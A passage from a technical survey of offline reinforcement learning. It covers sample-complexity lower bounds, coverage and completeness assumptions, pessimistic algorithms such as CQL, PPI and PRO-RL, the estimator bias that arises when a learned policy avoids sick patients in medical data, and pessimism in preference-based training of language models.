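Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that realizability would not be enough even with concentrability. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In their hardest problems, there are two actions, the class has just two functions and contains the Q-function of every policy, and the concentrability constant is at most 16. The number of records any algorithm needs still grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, which is on the order of a million for 10¹⁸ states.

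The difficulty comes from states in the data that no policy can reach. They create misleading correlations with reachable states, and the learner cannot tell the two apart. Collecting the data by running actual policies rules out such states, but Foster and colleagues show that the problem remains hard. The number of records must then grow with the number of states, or exponentially with either the concentrability constant or the horizon. Some further condition is therefore necessary, but it need not be completeness. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020) uses a stronger coverage assumption instead of completeness.

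### A good policy among the supported ones

Reviewer 3 asked what happens if all the supported policies are poor, and when the condition in Corollary 1 would hold for a reasonable ε. The authors agreed that it is hard to tell which policies are supported, but replied that the set is never trivial when b is small enough. But lowering b raises C. In the combination lock with random choices, the last correct step occurs in one in 1,024 ten-step episodes, or one in 10,240 records. Corollary 1 then requires b below 1/20,480, which puts C above 20,000, and each additional step roughly doubles C.

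Better algorithms cannot remove this difficulty in general. Chen and Jiang prove this with the tree described earlier, in which every end point gives a reward of 1 with probability ½, except for one that does so slightly more often. Finding it is like finding the best of |A|^H slot machines, where |A| is the number of actions and H the number of decisions. The result holds even for the most favourable data distribution and a complete function class. An algorithm free to explore could collect any dataset, because the transitions are known and deterministic, but it would still need exponentially many trials.

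Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, proves exponential lower bounds on the number of samples needed when Q-values are linear in known features. The bounds hold even when the algorithm sees exact rewards and transitions and has the best data distribution that anyone could choose in advance. In one version, the number of samples grows at least as (1/(1−γ))^((d−1)/2), where d is the number of features. With γ = 0.9 and 21 features, that is 10¹⁰. Foster and colleagues note that no data distribution satisfies concentrability in Zanette's problems, so these results are also about coverage.

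Data usually come from people or machines following a policy, which makes coverage harder still. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studies problems small enough to represent in a table, with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. If a fixed policy collects the data, finding a policy within ε of optimal can take on the order of A^min(S−1, H)/ε² episodes. If the experimenter can sample any state-action pair directly, the amount of data needed is only polynomial.

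Even when the policy that collects the data is within 2ε of optimal, halving that gap takes exponentially many episodes in the worst case. This is compatible with Corollary 2, which guarantees only a policy that is not much worse than the one that collected the data. Xiao and colleagues also criticise benchmarks whose data come from a noisy version of a near-optimal policy, because such data favour pessimistic algorithms. Liu and colleagues collected their CartPole data this way.

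### When coverage and completeness are not enough

Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that even completeness and coverage of an optimal policy do not guarantee efficient learning. In their example, the first action leads to a random state in one of two large groups, and each group leads to its own final state. The data include only one action, z, at both final states. This action is the best one at the final state reached from the second group. At the final state reached from the first group, z earns a lower reward than one of two other actions, and the learner cannot tell from the data which one.

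The learner therefore needs to know which first action leads to the second group. That action's average reward is slightly higher, by Δ, but detecting the difference takes on the order of 1/Δ² records. Alternatively, the learner can find the same intermediate state in two separate records, once as a destination and once as a starting point. With |S| states, this takes on the order of √|S| records. The learner needs this much data even though the optimal policy's state-action pairs appear in the data at least half as often as that policy visits them, and a class of four Q-functions satisfies ordinary completeness.

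Theorem 1 is consistent with this result because its guarantee weakens when states are rare. With a million intermediate states, each accounts for about one in three million records, so keeping them requires a C of at least three million. If the filter removes them, no policy is supported, because every policy passes through them. The filter also removes the two unrecorded actions, which makes the first group worth less than the second. All four Q-functions give both groups the same value, so the class is complete for the ordinary backup but not for the filtered one.

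## Other forms of pessimism in offline reinforcement learning since 2020

The filter in PPI and PQI requires an estimate of the data's density, a threshold, and nonnegative values. Other methods lower values by varying amounts instead of setting them to zero, and most drop at least one of these requirements.

### Training the Q-function to give low values

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed what the regression minimises. To the usual squared error, Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) adds a second quantity,

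α × (average Q-value of the learned policy's actions − average Q-value of the recorded actions),

where both averages run over the states in the data. Training therefore pushes down the values of actions that the policy favours more than the data do, and raises the others. If a table holds the Q-values, each one ends up at its target minus α(π(a|s)/p(a|s) − 1), where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of the action and p(a|s) is the action's share of the records in that state.

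In the earlier example, action A has an estimated value of 5 and action B has an estimated value of 9 from three records. Suppose α is 0.1 and the current policy always picks B. In the state with 403 records, B makes up 0.74% of the choices, so its value falls by about 13.3, to −4.3, and the policy switches to A. In the state with only 4 records, B makes up 75% of the choices and loses 0.03. Because CQL compares actions within a state, in this example it relies on the estimate from the rare state, as BCQL does. Preventing that would take an α above 3. At α = 3, an action with a 10% share of a well-covered state would lose 27 points if the policy always chose it.

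Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the policy's estimated value in each recorded state very likely does not exceed its true value. The required α grows as the rarest state becomes rarer. Individual Q-values can still be too high, because training raises some of them. CQL needs no density model and works with negative rewards. It adds fewer than 20 lines of code to standard algorithms, and Kumar and colleagues report that it often achieves two to five times the return of earlier methods.

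### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) subtract from each estimated Q-value a penalty that, with high probability, is at least as large as the estimation error. Online algorithms often add the same quantity as a bonus to encourage exploration. When states are few enough to count, the penalty for a state-action pair with N records is roughly 1/√N, times a factor that grows slowly with the required confidence.

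Among the 200 patients, treatment A has an estimated survival rate of 70% from 198 records. With that factor set to 1, subtracting a penalty of 7.1 points leaves 62.9%. Both patients given treatment B survived, but a penalty of 70.7 points lowers its estimate from 100% to 29.3%, so the algorithm picks A. If eight patients had received B and all had survived, the algorithm would pick B, but a filter that requires ten records would still exclude it.

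Good coverage of the best action is enough to keep the loss small. Suppose each action's estimated value is within its penalty of the true value. The chosen action's true value is then at least its penalised estimate, which is at least the best action's penalised estimate because the algorithm picks the highest. The best action's penalised estimate is at most twice its penalty below its true value, so if A is best, the loss is at most 14.2 points, however few records B has. Choosing the highest plain estimate guarantees only that the loss is at most the sum of the two penalties, or 77.8 points. Jamieson, in notes for a University of Washington course, draws the same contrast for sequences of decisions. The bound on the unpenalised method's loss depends on uncertainty under both the best policy and the learned one, while the bound for pessimistic value iteration depends only on uncertainty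 under the best policy.

Jin and colleagues prove that their method is optimal, up to factors of the horizon and the number of features, when rewards and next-state probabilities are linear in known features. They also don't assume that records are independent, so whoever collects the data may choose each action in light of earlier outcomes. They describe the 2020 algorithm as finding the optimal policy within a restricted class of policies, a restriction their own method does not need. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because Theorem 1 for the 2020 algorithm covers any policy if its visits to filtered pairs are counted in ε_ζ, and Jin and colleagues' penalty also becomes large along the path of a policy that the data do not cover.

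Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, analyse a similar penalty for problems with countable states. Their bound depends on C*, the coverage ratio for an optimal policy alone. They point out that Liu and colleagues effectively require a minimum frequency for every state-action pair a competing policy visits, which is why PPI's bound gets worse when densities are small. If an optimal policy spreads its visits evenly over 10,000 states and the data contain its choices half as often, C* is 2 but PPI's constant C is over 20,000. With γ = 0.9 and all hidden constants and logarithms set to 1, the 2021 bound requires about 2 × 10⁹ records to bring the error down to a tenth of the maximum value. PPI's bound requires about 8 × 10¹⁷, even with L still at 20. The newer bound requires fewer records partly because it covers only tabular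 problems, while PPI's covers general function classes.

Rashidinejad and colleagues also say that PQI's error grows as 1/(1−γ)⁴, compared with 1/(1−γ)^2.5 for their own method. With rewards of at most 1, the maximum value V is 1/(1−γ), so the fourth power matches PPI's bound, while PQI's bound has only the third power.

### The worst value function that fits the data

Penalising each state-action pair separately can be too pessimistic, because the errors may not be able to occur together. Suppose a decision earns no immediate reward and leads to state x or state y with equal chance, and the discount factor is 0.9. Every Q-function that fits the data gives the two states an average value of 60, although either state alone could be worth as little as 40. Separate lower bounds value the decision at 0.9 × 40 = 36, even though no Q-function that fits the data gives it a value below 0.9 × 60 =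 54.

*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) builds this idea into an algorithm. For each policy, the algorithm keeps every Q-function in the class that nearly satisfies the policy's Bellman equation on the data. It scores the policy by the lowest value that any of these functions gives it at the starting state, then returns the policy with the highest score. Agarwal co-wrote both this paper and the 2020 paper.

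A Q-function that satisfies the Bellman equation can still miss every individual target. If a decision leads to states worth 40 or 80 with equal chance, the correct Q-function predicts the average target. Xie and colleagues therefore fit a second function to the same targets and subtract its squared error from the Q-function's, which removes the error due to chance. This works only if the function class contains a function close to the true backup, so the method still needs completeness, though only under each policy's unfiltered backup.

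"Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning" (Xie et al., 2021) calls the 2020 result the closest to its own, but describes the filter as an "ad-hoc truncation of Bellman backups". Its method needs no density estimate and no cap on densities. It replaces C with C₂, which compares average squared Bellman errors under the competing policy with those under the data. C₂ is never larger than the density ratio, and it can be much smaller when the Q-functions generalise well between the states in the data and those the policy visits. In a linear problem where the data cover every feature but miss many states, PPI's guarantee can be too weak to be useful, while the guarantee based on C₂ still applies.

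When C₂ bounds the ratio for the competing policy, the sampling error is on the order of V√C₂/(1−γ) × √(L/n). With C₂ = 2, γ = 0.9, L = 20 and n = 1,000,000 records, this is about 0.06V if the hidden constant is 1. The true constant is probably well above 1, since the proof's tolerance alone contains a factor of 139. PPI's first term was about 4,500V with the same γ, L and n, and with C = 1,000.

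The algorithm requires users to set the tolerance for "nearly satisfies", which depends on how well the class can represent the true Q-values. Searching over every policy is also impractical. Xie and colleagues give a practical version, but in general its error shrinks only as n^(−1/5), so halving the error takes 32 times as much data instead of four times. They left benchmark tests to future work.

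Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill developed a related idea at about the same time in *Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In their method, a critic evaluates a policy and an actor improves it. The Q-functions are linear in known features. The critic shifts the fitted coefficients, within their margin of error, to make the policy's starting value as low as possible. If a coefficient is 10 with a margin of 2, for example, the critic might use 8. The Q-function stays linear, whereas subtracting a separate penalty from each state-action pair generally makes it nonlinear and so requires extra assumptions. Zanette and colleagues count the 2020 paper among those that relied on such "algorithm-specific assumptions". Their error bound depends on how well the data cover whichever policy is used for comparison, and no algorithm can improve on it by more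 than logarithmic factors. Xie and colleagues later used part of this analysis to correct a mistake in the conference version of their linear result.

In the same paper, Brunskill and her co-authors argue that pessimism should be based on an accurate estimate of uncertainty. Underestimating uncertainty leaves the coverage problem unsolved, while overestimating it produces policies that are too conservative and perform worse.

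### Replacing completeness with density ratios

Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, group the 2020 paper with pessimistic methods that weaken the coverage assumption but keep completeness or something stronger. Their algorithm, PRO-RL, also drops the completeness assumption. It learns a value for each state and a density ratio w(s, a), which is how often a good policy visits each state-action pair relative to how often the pair appears in the data. It then multiplies the action probabilities of the policy that produced the data by w and rescales them to sum to 1. If that policy is unknown, the algorithm first estimates it by imitation.

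PRO-RL chooses w to maximise reward minus a penalty for visiting state-action pairs in different proportions from the data. For example, say action L leads from the starting state to a recorded state worth 1, while action R leads to a state with no recorded actions, where one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. An optimal policy can start with either L or R, since it would take the right action after R. Without the penalty, the algorithm may choose R even with infinite data and then pick an action at random, for an average reward of 0.5.

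Foster and colleagues' impossibility result does not apply here, because Zhan and colleagues assume that a class of limited size contains the correct density ratio. This assumption replaces completeness and is also hard for users to check. But it concerns only the ratio and values for one regularised optimal policy, while completeness concerns the backup of every function in the class.

| Method | What it lowers | What it must estimate besides values | Guarantee |
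|---|---|---|---|
| PPI | Rare pairs, to zero | How often each pair occurs | Close to the best supported policy |
| CQL | Actions the policy favours more than the data do | Action frequencies, through samples from the data | Policy's value not overestimated, for large enough α |
| Pessimistic value iteration | Each Q-value, by its likely error | Size of that error | Loss depends on uncertainty along the best policy's path |
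| Bellman-consistent pessimism | Each policy's starting value | Which Q-functions fit the data | Close to any well-covered policy |
| PRO-RL | Policies whose visits differ from the data | Density ratio for one policy | Close to a well-covered optimal policy, without completeness |

### When pessimism is the wrong choice

Suppose the true survival rate for treatment B in the 200-patient example were 90%. A pessimistic algorithm would still choose A, at 70%, because with only two records, B's penalised estimate can't exceed 29.3%. An optimistic algorithm would correctly choose B.

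*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a general objection. It studies problems with one state and several actions, and scores each action by its average outcome plus c/√N, where N is the number of times the action was tried. A negative c is pessimistic, zero is neutral and a positive c is optimistic. For any c within a suitable range, the worst-case loss is within a logarithmic factor of the best that any algorithm can achieve. In the worst case, the least-tried action may be either the best or a bad one, and there is no way to tell which from the data. The paper also proves that no algorithm can come within a constant factor of the best reasonable algorithm on every problem, because doing well on one problem means doing arbitrarily worse, in relative terms, on another.

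The same paper contains much of the case for pessimism. Optimism does better when the data cover all the bad actions and miss the good ones, which is a stricter condition than the coverage of one good action that favors pessimism. Suppose the data cover a random five of ten actions very well and the others barely at all. Pessimism then has a better error bound than optimism for at least 251 of the 252 possible sets of five. With two actions, it is guaranteed the better bound in only half the cases. In simulations, pessimism was also best on almost every problem once there were many actions.

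Xiao and colleagues also propose judging an algorithm's loss against the difficulty of predicting the best action's value. By this standard, pessimism is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while optimistic and neutral rules can do arbitrarily worse. The standard favours pessimism by design, since it requires a small loss only when the data cover the best action well. This requirement seems reasonable for medical records if doctors usually choose good treatments, but it gives no reason to trust pessimism when they don't.

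Rashidinejad and colleagues' optimality results also depend on which problems they consider. They take the worst case only over problems where the data cover an optimal policy to a given degree, while Xiao and colleagues fix the number of records per action and let any action be best. Even under the coverage condition, pessimism is not always the best method. If the best of several actions appears in more than half the records, the error from choosing the most common action shrinks exponentially with the amount of data. The pessimistic rule cannot match this unless its user knows in advance that the data are this good.

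### Policies that avoid the sickest patients

Brunskill argued for restraint before the 2020 preprint appeared, in a February talk that year subtitled "Constraining Decision Policies Learned from the Past to Ensure Good Futures". *Curbing Our Enthusiasm* (Brunskill, 2020) describes algorithms that quickly learned personalised policies from past data in a detailed diabetes simulator. Her later work with Liu applies constraints to a different kind of estimate.

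PPI and most of the methods above assume that the recorded state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Importance sampling avoids this assumption by estimating a new policy's value from reweighted recorded outcomes, giving more weight to patients whose treatment the new policy would have been likely to choose. Two of its drawbacks are that it needs data on everything the new policy would do and that its estimates tend to have high variance (Brunskill, 2022, quiz in the Stanford lecture *Batch / Offline RL Policy Learning*).

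Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, show that a policy can also raise its estimated value by effectively excluding patients with poor outcomes from the estimate. Suppose half of all patients arrive fairly healthy and have a 90% survival rate, while the other half arrive very sick and have a 50% rate. If the policy gives every very sick patient a treatment that no similar patient received, those patients have zero weight. The usual version of the estimate, which divides by the total weight, then rises from 70% to 90%. This increase does not reflect any benefit to patients, because a hospital cannot choose who arrives sick.

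Their own example includes negative rewards. In half the situations, one action earns 1 and the others earn 0. In the rest, half the actions earn −1 and the others earn −5. The best possible average is 0. With few records, a policy that avoids every recorded action with a poor outcome has an estimated value of 1. If there are many situations and actions, its true value is about −1.5, because it is guessing in almost every situation.

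Adding a constant to make all rewards positive does not help, because dividing by the total weight cancels the effect. Requiring treatments to have a minimum probability under an estimated version of the doctors' policy does not reliably prevent the problem either. In a large state space, almost every state occurs only once, so the estimated probabilities of the other treatments are guesses from a model, and the requirement may allow treatments that no similar patient received.

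The 2022 algorithm, POELA, instead allows only *eligible actions*, those that the data contain for nearby states. This works somewhat like a count and doesn't require a model of the data's density. The researchers tested it on a medical simulator, continuous control tasks and the MIMIC sepsis records, where it chose among 25 doses, as in the earlier sepsis example. For a sequence of states from one patient, the eligible doses differed considerably from those that passed a probability threshold, and neither rule was always stricter. The researchers report higher estimated rewards on the sepsis records than earlier methods, with enough matching patients to make the estimates reasonably reliable. These estimates come from past records, and no doctor treated patients with the learned policy.

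The same flaw affects the choice among trained policies. Researchers often train several policies on one part of the data and use another part to pick the best. If both steps use importance sampling, a policy that avoids sick patients in the first part can look good in the second because it avoids them there too. Brunskill had earlier worked with Philip Thomas and others on methods that replace an existing policy only if there is high confidence that the new one is better. Liu and colleagues noted in 2020 that this approach needs a list of candidate policies short enough to check one by one. Zanette and colleagues add that guarantees based on importance sampling are much looser than those that assume an adequate state.

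### The deployment warning and recent work

In the July 2020 preprint, Liu and colleagues cautioned that "more work is needed" before anyone could reliably deploy these methods. Pointing to their Hopper runs, they wrote that no batch algorithm offered low variability between runs, a reliable way to stop once it had found a good policy, or a sharp confidence interval for the policy's performance.

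Later theory has made the most progress on the last of these. Bellman-consistent pessimism and the pessimistic critic both compute a lower bound on a policy's value as they learn, but this is only one side of an interval, and it holds only if the function class is adequate. Deciding when to stop training means choosing among policies from different stages, so it raises the selection problem described above. The guarantees give little information about how much results vary between runs of a neural network, because they assume that the algorithm solves each fitting problem accurately.

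Recent work also tries to avoid excessive pessimism. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) replace CQL's one-step backup with one that follows the recorded decisions for several steps before using an estimated value. With λ = 0.7, for instance, 30% of the weight goes to the one-step target and 70% to longer ones. This keeps estimates closer to the value of the policy that produced the data, so the algorithm needs less additional pessimism. Kim and Oh prove that the learned policy does at least as well as the data-collecting policy, and they report consistent gains over one-step methods on D4RL. These results leave the method largely untested where outcomes are random, as in healthcare.

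Researchers now apply pessimism to data that contain people's preferences instead of rewards. *OPRIDE* (2026) builds on Xie and colleagues' algorithm, using a separate reward function in place of recorded rewards. χ²-Preference Optimization trains language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and its guarantee requires the data to cover only one good policy. It penalises departures from the original model with the χ² divergence, which depends on the squares of the probability ratios. If the original model gives an answer 1% of the time and the new model always gives it, the χ² divergence is 99. The more common Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 4.6, so it does much less to discourage answers that the data hardly cover.
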